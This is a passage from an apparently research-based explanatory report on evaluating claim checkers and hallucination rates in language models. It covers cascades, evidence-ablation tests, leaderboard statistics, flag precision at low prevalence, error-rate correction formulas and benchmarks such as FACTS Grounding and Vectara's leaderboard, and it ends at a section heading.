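Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the judges' outputs, and the program learns the weights w₁ to w₁₀ and the constant b from claims that people have labelled. A reliable judge gets a large weight. A judge that mostly repeats another's verdicts adds little, and unlike a simple vote, the regression can account for this. The program cross-fits the weights, meaning it learns them from one part of the labelled data, tests them on another, and then rotates the parts.

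Hobbs and Hinson report that, on eight collections, RAIM's balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points below that of a leading large model, at about a 64th of the price. RAIM also uses the judges' outputs to test whether the panel is likely to beat its best member. This test is useful before paying for ten models, but someone must first label claims from the relevant subject.

A cascade saves money in a different way, by sending only some claims to an expensive model. In Do Rosario and Atef's version, Jev checks every claim and returns p, the probability that the evidence supports it. Its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. If the threshold is 0.80, a claim with p = 0.95 passes and a claim with p = 0.04 fails, because Jev is confident about both. A claim with p = 0.62 goes to GPT-6 Astra, which gives the final verdict. These are the results on the 495 claims:

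| | Balanced accuracy | Catch rate | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 76.8% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 85.9% | $8.93 |
| Cascade, sending on about 30% | 74.1% | 80.8% | $2.92 |

The balanced accuracies here are averages over 11 collections, while the catch rates are calculated from all the claims pooled together. The cascade cost a third as much as Astra and scored slightly higher, but the difference in score is well within the margin of error. It also let through more unsupported claims than Astra. It cost 61 times as much as Jev alone and scored 0.8 points higher, which could also be due to chance.

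Do Rosario and Atef then sent a similar share of claims, chosen at random, to Astra. This scored 73.4% and cost $2.81, and they could not distinguish the result statistically from Astra's. Choosing claims by Jev's confidence worked slightly better than choosing at random at every budget they tried, but 495 claims were too few to show that the advantage was real. So most of the saving came from sending fewer claims to Astra, and there is little evidence that the choice of claims mattered.

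One reason is that Jev's confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes. Of the claims it gave about a 5% chance of being supported, annotators had marked 29% as supported. A cascade never sends these claims to the second model, because Jev appears sure of them. If a program could send on exactly the claims that Jev gets wrong, the score would rise to 82.9%. Both models would still get 66 claims wrong, about three times as many as if their errors were independent.

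Choosing a cascade's threshold on the same claims used to score it can also make the cascade look better than it is. When Do Rosario and Atef did this, balanced accuracy was 75.8% instead of 74.1%. Both work for a company that sells claim checking and so have a commercial interest in cheap methods, although most of their findings are unfavorable to the cascade. They also released their predictions and code.

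Li and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance and got a better result. On 1,610 pairs of answers, their cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of its price. Liu and colleagues built cascades entirely from decision models, starting with the strongest, and gained 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single model on three of five types of error. But they chose the settings using the same items they tested on, so those gains are probably overstated.

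Escalation can't help when the stronger model makes the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of scoring work against written criteria, examined cases where Jev was confident and wrong. General-purpose models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts. Before building a cascade, it helps to collect the first model's confident errors and check how many the stronger model would correct.

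### Whether the checker uses the source

A large model may judge a claim using information from its training instead of the passage. This does no harm when the passage agrees with that information. But if a leaflet about a footbridge doesn't name the designer, a model trained on text saying that Calder designed it might wrongly accept the leaflet as support for that claim. An ordinary accuracy test can't detect this problem if the claims people have labelled as supported are mostly ones the model would label true without the passage.

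Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test whether a model's answer depends on the evidence by taking that evidence away. The model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It answers that the sentences support the claim, refute it, or don't give enough information, and cites the sentences it used. A program then deletes the cited sentences and asks again, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds. Once the evidence is gone, the model should answer that there isn't enough information.

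In one example, sentence 1 of the source supports the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the program removed that sentence, a small Llama model still classified the claim as supported and cited sentence 7, which does not support it.

The simplest of the three scores, immediate sensitivity, measures the effect of the first deletion. It equals 1 − a₁/a₀, where a₀ is the model's accuracy with all the evidence and a₁ is the share of verdicts that still match the original correct label after one deletion. If a model starts at 80% accuracy and 60% of its verdicts still match after the deletion, its sensitivity is 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 0.25, which is low. A model that always detected the missing evidence would score 1. The other two scores use the last round and the average over all rounds.

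Deng and colleagues may go too far in concluding that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence they receive. A document can contain two sentences that each support the claim, so a model may be right to keep its verdict after one is deleted. A model might also cite the wrong sentence in the first round, which would leave the real evidence in place. Repeating the deletions reduces both problems, and many verdicts still persisted through every round, which suggests that something other than the evidence is affecting them.

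Their remedy, a training method called REAL, resembles MiniCheck's use of deleted sentences. It trains a model to label each claim correctly when given the full evidence, and to answer that there isn't enough information when the supporting sentences are removed. Annotators often mark one good sentence and leave others unmarked, so removing only the marked sentences would leave some claims with enough evidence to judge, and "not enough information" would be the wrong answer. To find the unmarked sentences, Deng and colleagues had three other models search for evidence, and marked any sentence that most of them chose. On four collections, models trained this way depended more on the evidence than models trained only on complete examples.

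Anyone can run a small version of the test before relying on a checker, by taking 20 claims that it accepts, deleting every sentence that supports them from the sources, and running the checker again. If it still accepts most of the claims, its verdicts are weak evidence that a source supports a claim.

### Naming the type of error

To correct a summary, an editor needs to know what is wrong with it. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained a checker to find the relevant evidence, identify which of six types of error the summary contains, explain the error and suggest a correction. The examples here are invented and assume this source: "Ruth Calder designed the footbridge. Joan Pike designed the bandstand. The council expected the footbridge to cost £9,000. The footbridge opened in May 1964, after the council closed the ford."

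| Type | Claim with the error |
|---|---|
| Predicate (what happened) | "The footbridge cost £9,000." |
| Entity (who or what) | "Joan Pike designed the footbridge." |
| Circumstance (when, where or how) | "The footbridge opened in May 1962." |
| Co-reference (who did which thing) | "Calder designed the footbridge and the bandstand." |
| Discourse link (order or cause) | "The council closed the ford after the footbridge opened." |
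| Extrinsic (added information) | "The footbridge won a design award." |

To make training examples, a language model writes a correct claim from a document and finds the sentences that support it. It then inserts a specified type of error and records what it changed, so the label, explanation and correction are known. This produced 15,660 examples. People who reviewed 100 of them agreed that the inserted error was valid 95% of the time.

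The test set has 519 examples checked by hand. The score is the average accuracy across the six error types and the claims with no error. Two versions of the trained checker scored 90.9% and 92.3%, while the best general-purpose model, GPT-4o with one worked example, scored 64.7%. GPT-5 scored 49.1% and labelled only 41% of the correct claims as correct. The general-purpose models had the most trouble with reversed order or cause, and none identified more than 27% of these errors.

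The trained checker had an advantage because the same procedure produced its training examples and the errors in the test. On FRANK, an older collection, Bai and colleagues scored only whether each model detected an error, and the lead almost disappeared. The trained checker that had done better on the first test scored 77.2%, and GPT-5 scored 76.5%. The training teaches a model to use these six labels, but it is less clear that it helps the model find errors that other systems make naturally.

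### Checking numbers and identifiers with rules

Some sources are structured data, such as a table of prices or the output of a calculation. A program can check many details against them exactly, without a language model. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, does this for credit card advice. An optimisation program works out which cards suit a household's spending, and a language model writes the explanation. Along with each claim, the model has to list the evidence, names and numbers that the claim uses. Four rules, which Gupta calls gates, then check the list:

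- Each evidence identifier must exist in the program's output.
- Each name must be on the list of permitted names.
- Each number must match a number in the output exactly.
- Each type of claim must cite the right type of evidence. A comparison of two cards, for example, must cite the record showing which card wins in that spending category.

If a claim fails, the program can send it back to the model once with the reason. The user sees only the claims that pass. In one example, the model wrote that one card beat another on dining by $691.60. The figure was in the data, but the claim failed because the losing card wasn't on the permitted list.

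Repair raised the share of claims that passed the rules from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 52.1% to 54.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet also made fewer claims after repair, so the average number that reached the user fell from 7.15 to 6.67. The rejections don't mean that most of the explanations were false, because a true statement can break the fourth rule by citing the wrong kind of record. After one round of repair, at least 97% of the rejected claims from each of the three models tested broke that rule.

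Exact matching rejects some claims needlessly. The rules treat 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers, and in a small study human raters accepted several claims that had failed for this reason. Comparing values instead of characters would fix this. A more serious weakness is that the rules check only the model's list, not the sentence. If the model writes that a card earns $900 a year but leaves the figure off its list, the claim can pass all four rules even if the figure is wrong.

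## Measuring how good a checker is

Researchers test a checker on claims that people have already labelled as supported or unsupported. The keep rate is the share of claims labelled supported that the checker accepts, and the catch rate is the share of claims labelled unsupported that it rejects. Both rates are needed, because a checker that accepts every claim has a keep rate of 100% but a catch rate of 0%.

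### The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard

LLM-AggreFact, the public ranking of checkers, combines eleven datasets that expert annotators labelled. The datasets include summaries of news articles and meetings, sentences from Wikipedia, and chatbots' answers to questions. The test has 29,320 claims, and about 22% are unsupported.

The leaderboard calculates balanced accuracy on each of eleven datasets and takes the unweighted average. Balanced accuracy prevents a checker from scoring well by favouring the more common label. In RAGTruth, the largest dataset, 92% of the claims are supported. A checker that accepted all of them would be right 92% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

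Hobbs and Hinson recorded the leaderboard on 15 November 2026. Decision models held the top five places:

| System | Company | Average | ExpertQA | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5 | 60.4 | 89.0 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0 | 59.0 | 89.6 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7 | 60.6 | 90.3 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7 | 59.9 | 90.9 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5 | 60.2 | 91.6 |

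The average scores of the top five systems differ by at most one point, but each system scores about 30 points higher on REVEAL than on ExpertQA. The type of text therefore affects the score far more than the choice among these five, and an average of 79 is a poor predictor of how well any of them will do on a particular company's documents.

### GauntletScore

Hobbs and Hinson reported a score of 79.51 for their own system, GauntletScore, in November 2026. They founded and own shares in Genstrata, the company that sells GauntletScore. The system combines three models, which they call readers. Readers A and B are commercial decision models, and Reader C is a large general-purpose model. The company keeps the models' names secret.

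The system checks a claim in five steps:

1. A fast reader works out what kind of claim it is and what needs checking.
2. The program asks the readers about each part of the claim, using questions with a fixed set of answers.
3. It stores every answer, along with the reader and the source.
4. A fixed formula combines the answers. It starts from even odds that the claim is supported and multiplies the odds by a number for each answer. If a "yes" were three times as likely for a supported claim as for an unsupported one, for example, the odds would become 3 to 1, or 75%. The formula limits the effect of any single answer and counts evidence with a shared origin only once.
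5. The program counts a contradiction only if two readers agree on it. If the readers disagree, a weighted vote decides.

Reader C is slower and more expensive, so the program skips it when A and B are both confident that the source supports the claim. The program skipped C for 20% of the test claims, and 98.7% of its verdicts on those claims were right.

Hobbs and Hinson chose their rules using a separate set of claims, then froze the system before running the test so they could not adjust it to suit the test claims. They also committed in advance to a plan for stopping early, ran every claim once in random order, and did not look at individual results until the final score was fixed.

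A bootstrap, which redraws claims at random from each dataset many times and recalculates the score each time, gave a 95% interval of 78.47 to 80.53. This interval contains nimble-v4-max's score of 79.45, so the test can't show which system is better. It is also about twice as wide as the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard.

The comparison with the readers is more informative. GauntletScore never asks Reader C to judge a whole claim at once, so Hobbs and Hinson tested it alone in a separate run on a sample of 2,992 claims:

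| | Claims tested | Keep rate | Catch rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | All | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Reader A alone | All | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Reader B alone | All | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% |
| GauntletScore | Sample | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Reader C alone | Sample | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

GauntletScore beat Reader A by 1.66 points, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 2.53. Its lead over Reader C was only 0.37 points, which could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that the combination is more accurate than its strictest reader alone. It does, however, record the answers behind each verdict. Hobbs and Hinson also used a single question of their own for each reader, and a better question might have raised the readers' scores.

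Anyone can use the published predictions and scoring script to confirm the score of 79.51, but nobody outside the company can rerun the system. The test covered only part of the product, because the developers turned off its web search and its comparison of different sources.

### Checkers with equal scores

GauntletScore and Reader C have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but Reader C rejects more claims of both kinds. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found larger differences among five older checkers. Its 14 datasets include RAGTruth split into four parts. GPT-4 Turbo and a small checker called Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had similar average scores, 76.2% and 77.4%. But on five datasets, both flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one flagged. On ExpertQA, they had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo kept 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported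 ones, while the small checker did nearly the reverse.

These differences matter when someone uses a checker to estimate how often a model makes unsupported claims. On one set of summaries, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the remaining share of unsupported claims by 12.3 points and another checker overestimated it by 11.2. The errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points when a single unsupported claim failed the whole summary.

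Godbole and Jia also found that the checkers relied heavily on matching words. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source, so a sentence copied from the council's minutes with one date changed is harder to catch than an invented sentence. The checkers also tended to reject supported claims that used different wording, such as careful paraphrases.

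### How often a flag is right

A person reviewing flagged claims needs to know how many of the flags are right. This depends on how common unsupported claims are, as well as on the checker. Suppose a company checks 1,000 claims, and 50 of them (5%) are unsupported. If GauntletScore and Reader A perform at their average rates, the results will be roughly these:

| | GauntletScore | Reader A alone |
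|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 39 | 33 |
| Supported claims flagged | 172 | 104 |
| Total flags | 211 | 137 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 24% |
| Unsupported claims missed | 11 | 17 |

More than four fifths of GauntletScore's flags are false alarms because there are 19 supported claims for every unsupported one. Wrongly flagging 18.1% of a large group produces more flags than correctly catching 77.2% of a small one. If u is the share of claims that are unsupported, k the keep rate and c the catch rate, then:

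share of flags that are right = u·c / (u·c + (1 − u)(1 − k))

Reader A has the higher share of correct flags but misses more errors. GauntletScore raises about 13 extra false alarms for each extra error it catches, so it is the better choice only if missing an error is at least 13 times as bad as having to review a false alarm. If half the claims were unsupported, GauntletScore would catch 53 more errors per thousand claims and raise 36 more false alarms, and the extra reviewing would be much easier to justify.

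The same effect appears in the published results. On RAGTruth, where 7.8% of the claims are unsupported, GauntletScore's rates imply that about 34% of its flags were right, compared with 48% for Reader A. The share of correct flags falls further as errors become rarer. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models could spot faulty references. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of them but also flagged 41% of the correct references. If 2% of the references in a batch were faulty, only about 4% of its flags would be right.

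*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a study of datasets built by automatic detectors, argues that the two error rates carry over from one collection to another, but the share of flags that are correct does not. For checkers, even the two rates vary widely. GauntletScore's keep rate ranged from 60.5% on ExpertQA to 96.0% on REVEAL, and its catch rate from 57.9% on AggreFact-CNN to 92.7% on WiCE. The 5% example uses averages, so results for a real collection could be much better or worse.

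Checkers can also raise many false alarms on a new kind of text. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested two existing detectors on answers from a legal chatbot. The detectors caught 97% and 98% of the hallucinations, but only 31% and 28% of their flags were right. The chatbot's answers often contained questions, suggestions and common-sense remarks, which the detectors marked as hallucinations. Running the detectors only on statements that can be checked would avoid some of these false alarms.

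### Correcting a measured error rate

In the example, GauntletScore flags about 21% of the claims, although only 5% are unsupported. Anyone who reported the flagged share as the error rate would exaggerate it by a factor of four. But if the checker's two rates are known, it is possible to work backwards to the true figure. The flagged share, f, consists of the errors caught and the false alarms:

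f = u·c + (1 − u)(1 − k)

Solving for u gives:

u = (f − (1 − k)) / (k + c − 1)

With the figures from the example, u = (0.21 − 0.181) / (0.819 + 0.772 − 1) = 0.029 / 0.591 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade answers.

The uncorrected flagged share can also be too low. At GauntletScore's average rates, this happens when more than about 44% of the claims are unsupported, because missed errors then outnumber false alarms. Below that level, the flagged share is too high.

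The correction is very sensitive to the keep rate when errors are rare. If the keep rate on the company's own text were 84% instead of 81.9%, the same 21% of flags would imply that 8% of the claims were unsupported. If it were 79%, the answer would be zero. Lee and colleagues therefore advise labelling a sample by hand to estimate both rates, and including the uncertainty from that sample in the result. The approximate standard error is:

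√( f(1 − f)/n + (1 − u)²·k(1 − k)/s + u²·c(1 − c)/r ) / (k + c − 1)

Here n is the number of claims checked, and s and r are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims in the hand-labelled sample. With 100 of each and a very large n, the 95% interval in the example extends about 12 points either side of 5%, so the estimate is almost useless. With 1,000 supported and 100 unsupported claims, it extends about 4 points. Uncertainty in the catch rate hardly matters here because u² is tiny, so most of the labelling effort should go to supported claims. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

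The formula also becomes unstable when k + c is close to 1, because it divides by a number close to zero. A checker like this is hardly better than guessing, and no correction will make it useful. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* against using rates measured on one model's answers to correct the results for another model. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, k + c − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Sharing rates between the two models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

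Godbole and Jia had a similar problem with RAGTruth. They measured a checker's rates on one model's answers and used them to correct the estimated error rates of five others. The correction helped on only one of the four parts of the dataset. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, it increased the average error in the estimates from 3.9 to 15.3 points. It did especially badly when they measured the rates on the most accurate model, which made too few unsupported claims to estimate the catch rate well.

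A better method was to adjust the checker's threshold until the flagged share matched the labelled share for one model, then use that threshold for the others. The average error fell on all four parts, to between 1.9 and 6.0 points. It is still safest to label some claims from each model in the comparison.

### Setting the threshold

Many checkers return a probability, p, that the source supports a claim, and accept the claim if p is above 0.5. That threshold makes sense only if missing an error and raising a false alarm cost the same. If a missed error costs M and a false alarm costs A, flagging a claim is worthwhile when (1 − p)·M is greater than p·A. The checker should therefore flag a claim when:

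p < M / (M + A)

If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for the probability that a claim is supported is 10/11, or about 0.91, so the checker should flag any claim with more than a 9% chance of being unsupported.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 91% of the claims given a probability of 0.91 are supported. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed threshold can't guarantee error rates when a model is overconfident. Do Rosario and Atef found that Jev was overconfident for probabilities between about 0.92 and 0.98, so it would accept some claims just above this threshold that it should flag.

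A checker calibrated on one collection can give wrong probabilities on another just because errors are rarer there. Suppose a checker is calibrated on claims of which 40% are unsupported, and gives a new claim p = 0.70. The odds that the claim is unsupported are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. If only 5% of the claims in the new collection are unsupported, adjusting for the difference multiplies those odds by (5/95) / (40/60), or 0.079. This gives odds of 0.034, a probability of about 3%. The adjustment raises p to about 0.97, so the claim passes the 0.91 threshold instead of being flagged. This assumes that the checker responds to supported claims in the same way in both collections, and likewise to unsupported claims.

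A cascade can also send the less certain claims to a person instead of a second model. Do Rosario and Atef tried several confidence limits for Jev. At the strictest limit, Jev answered only 35.2% of the claims and accepted 2.1% of the unsupported claims it answered, compared with 23.2% when it answered every claim. Someone else would then have to check nearly two thirds of the claims, and the 2.1% is based on a small number of claims.

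Choosing the lowest limit that gives the required accuracy on a labelled sample doesn't ensure the same accuracy on new claims. If 95 of the 100 accepted claims in the sample are right, the true accuracy could still be about 90%. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) found that limits chosen this way missed the required accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. A stricter method, which requires a lower bound on the accuracy to meet the target, never failed in those evaluations, but it doesn't protect against a change in the material. A limit set for Jev in English met a 95% accuracy target in only 8 of 51 other language settings. Most of the study's material consisted of short user requests, so the exact figures may not apply to claim checking.

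### Hard summaries

A checker's score also depends on which claims are in the test. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses summaries chosen because popular detectors disagreed on them. The set has 75 passages, each with summaries by ten models. The best detector, which used GPT-4o to check each claim separately, had a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, and most were close to 50%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They cover detectors from 2025 and earlier, and selecting cases where detectors disagreed made low scores likely, because at least one detector must be wrong in each case. Bao and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for ordinary summaries.

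In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) built a judge called FaithJudge and tested it on FaithBench. FaithJudge is given examples of other models' mistakes before it grades a summary. For each summary in FaithBench, the examples came from the nine other summaries of the same passage, along with the hallucinations people had marked in them, references to the passage, and labels showing whether each hallucination was unwanted, harmless or doubtful. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached 84.0% balanced accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the best method without the examples on the same data.

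FaithJudge accepted 176 of the 203 summaries that people had marked as consistent and caught 322 of the 396 with clear hallucinations. These figures leave out summaries with only doubtful or harmless additions, which it classified unreliably. Its catch rate rose as the researchers gave it more examples. The method suits a fixed test, such as the hallucination leaderboard run by Vectara, the company where most of the researchers worked. It is less useful for checking a summary of a new document, because people would first have to mark up several other summaries of that document.

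### Disputed labels and small samples

All these scores treat the human labels as correct. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They ran four large models on the claims and had people inspect the cases where a model disagreed with the label and its reasoning seemed sound. They concluded that 6.7% of the claims had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a summary called Manchester United "the Red Devils" but the article did not, so an annotator who doesn't follow football might reasonably mark the claim as unsupported.

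The true share of bad labels may be higher, because nobody inspected the claims on which all four models agreed with the label. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking of nine checkers. A specialised checker with 7 billion parameters fell from second place to fifth as three larger models moved ahead of it.

Annotators also overlook errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), a language model suggested possible errors in a labelled dataset and people reviewed the suggestions. The number of marked errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Under the original labels, a checker would have lost points for finding one of the missing errors.

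Wrong labels distort scores most in datasets with few supported or few unsupported claims. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims in the leaderboard's test. GauntletScore caught 33 of them and Reader A caught 21, and this dataset accounts for about half of GauntletScore's overall lead over Reader A. Because the leaderboard weights all datasets equally, each of these 57 claims can change the final average by 0.08 points. GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max are only 0.06 points apart, so a single wrong label could reverse their order.

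Some of those labels are doubtful. In Seo and colleagues' sample, AggreFact-CNN had 47 claims labelled unsupported, and only 21 remained after the review. If the 57 test claims have similar problems, some of the errors GauntletScore was counted as missing may not be errors.

Smaller tests are even less stable. The sample of 495 claims in Do Rosario and Atef's study included only four unsupported ones from RAGTruth. Jev caught all four in the main run, for a balanced accuracy of 92.7% on that dataset. In an earlier run, it missed one and scored 79.0%.

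The labels in LLM-AggreFact are also public, so a model may have seen them during training. GauntletScore scored 79.26 on a fresh batch of development claims and 79.51 on the test, which suggests that its developers didn't fit their rules too closely to the claims they had worked on. But its models may still have seen both sets in training, as may those of every other system on the leaderboard. An organisation can avoid this problem by testing a checker on a few hundred claims from its own unpublished documents, labelled by two people who discuss their disagreements. This also measures the checker on the kind of text it will have to check.

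## Measuring how often a model departs from the documents it is given

To score models, a tester chooses a set of documents and a task for each one, collects each model's answers, and has a judge mark whether the document supports each answer. The tester then reports the share of each model's answers that the documents don't support. All the models need the same documents, instructions and judge, because changing any of these can change the rate.

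The rate is an estimate. If a model fails a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose a council has a model summarise the minutes of 200 meetings and finds unsupported claims in 20 of the summaries. The rate is 10%, with a margin of about 4 points either way. This margin accounts for chance in which meetings were picked, but not for mistakes by the judge.

### Rates per answer and rates per claim

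Most published rates count whole answers, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer. A rate per claim can rank the same models differently, as this invented example shows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 100 | 100 |
| Claims in each summary | 5 | 20 |
| Unsupported claims in total | 10 | 20 |
| Summaries with an unsupported claim | 10 | 20 |
| Rate per claim | 2% | 1% |
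| Rate per answer | 10% | 20% |

Model B makes half as many errors per claim, but its summaries are twice as likely to contain an error because they are four times as long. If each claim has the same chance q of being unsupported, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1%, that chance is 39% for an answer with 50 claims.

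Errors often cluster in a few answers. If Model B had misread two tables and made all 20 errors in two summaries, its rate per answer would be 2%, but its rate per claim would still be 1%. Someone who forwards summaries without checking them needs the rate per answer, while an editor who corrects each summary learns more from the rate per claim, which indicates how many corrections to expect.

### FACTS Grounding

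Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) introduced a test of 1,719 tasks, each with a document, a user's request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. In one task, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and what they mean for human window cleaners. The documents can be up to 32,000 tokens long (roughly 20,000 words), but they average only 2,500 tokens according to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), so the overall score mostly reflects short documents.

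People wrote the requests, and the researchers removed any that needed creativity, mathematics, expert knowledge or complex reasoning. This makes it more likely that a failure means the model departed from the document, rather than that the task was too hard. But the scores may make models look more reliable than they would be in work that needs such reasoning, such as comparing contracts.

The organisers published 860 of the tasks and kept 859 private so that developers can't train models on the whole test. The documents came from the web, so models may have seen them in training. Jacovi and colleagues argue that this matters less than usual because the requests are new and the test measures whether a model keeps to the document rather than whether it remembers it.

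Judging has two passes. The first throws out answers that dodge the request. Without it, a model could get a high score by being vague. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could write that the company "faced challenges", which is supported by the document but doesn't explain the fall. In the original version, an answer failed the first pass only if all three judges agreed that it dodged the request. On a labelled sample, each judge alone missed at least 63% of the answers that did, so the pass removes only the worst. It lowered most models' scores by 1 to 5 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

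The second pass fails an answer that makes even one claim that the document doesn't support. Greetings, opinions and other remarks that need no evidence don't count. The wording of the judge's instructions strongly affects its verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven sets of instructions on 402 answers that people had labelled. When they asked GPT-4o for a single verdict on the whole answer, it caught 6% of the unsupported answers. When they asked it to label each sentence and quote the evidence, it caught 68%, but the share of supported answers it accepted fell from 99% to 83%.

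The final score is the average, across judges, of the share of answers each judge passes. Jacovi and colleagues used judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic because they found that models rated their own answers about 3.2% higher on average than other models' answers. Averaging reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

### What version 2 changed

The second version, which Cheng and colleagues describe, keeps the tasks but replaces the three judges with two newer ones and slightly changes their instructions. The researchers compared possible judges on 320 answers that people had labelled. The rates below follow from the precision and recall they published, and they count whole answers:

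| Judge | Version | Keep rate | Catch rate | Share of answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 98.8% | 14.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88.5% | 29.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 78.6% | 27.9% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 83.3% | 48.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 72.6% | 67.6% | 64.1% |

People had passed 79% of these answers. On average, the old judges passed 86% and the new ones 70%. The old judges' scores were too high. The new judges catch far more unsupported answers but also reject more good ones, so their scores are probably too low.

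Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page of developers' self-reported results, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under the first version. Cheng and colleagues report 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro under the second. The preview and the later model may differ, but the change of judges alone could explain a drop this large.

These are some of the scores that Cheng and colleagues published in 2025:

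| Model | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | ±2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | ±2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | ±2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | ±3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | ±2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | ±2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2% | ±2.2 |

By March 2026, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko, GPT-5.2 was in first place with 76.17%.

When a model scores 74.2%, the quarter of its answers that fail include dodged requests and good answers that the judges wrongly rejected, as well as answers with unsupported claims. Correcting for the judges' error rates, as described in the previous section, would put the share of bad answers at about 10%, with a margin of around 10 points either way because the labelled sample is small. The published margins of about 2 points don't include this uncertainty. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one will fail.

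The comparison between models may be slightly unfair, because the second version has judges from Google and OpenAI but none from Anthropic or xAI. If each new judge scores its own developer's models about 3 points too high, averaging the two judges' scores would leave those models with an advantage of about 1.5 points. That is too small to explain the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, but it could change the order of models with closer scores.

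### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, runs a leaderboard for summaries. The current version, launched in late 2025, uses more than 7,700 private articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are simple, such as a journalist's account of having panic attacks. The rest are more complex, such as a manual on how a chip's pins control a device's startup.

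Vectara gives each model an article and tells it to summarise the article without inferring anything or using its own knowledge. The summary must be no longer than a fifth of the article. Vectara's own checker, HHEM, then scores the summary between 0 and 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations, and the published rate is their share of all summaries. "Hallucination" here means that the article doesn't support the summary, which may still be true.

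A model may also reply that it can't summarise the article. FACTS Grounding would fail an answer that avoids the request, but Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports a separate answer rate. Its launch ranking included only models that answered at least 95% of the time, though refusals within that limit can still distort the hallucination rate. If a model would make errors on 10% of the articles but refuses 5%, all of which it would have got wrong, its published rate falls to 5/95, or about 5.3%.

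At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The pattern seems to have continued. On 22 October 2026, the newest models from four leading developers reportedly had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while the older GPT-4.1 had 5.6%. With this many articles, the margin of error on a rate of 13.6% is about 0.8 points, so chance can't explain most of these differences.

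Vectara has a commercial interest in the results because it sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations. Its announcement of the leaderboard ends by recommending both. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but people outside the company can't check them on the same articles, which Vectara keeps private for the same good reason as the organisers of FACTS Grounding. Vectara's own researchers have also acknowledged problems with current detectors and, as Tamber and colleagues explain, developed FaithJudge in response.

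### Why newer models might have higher rates

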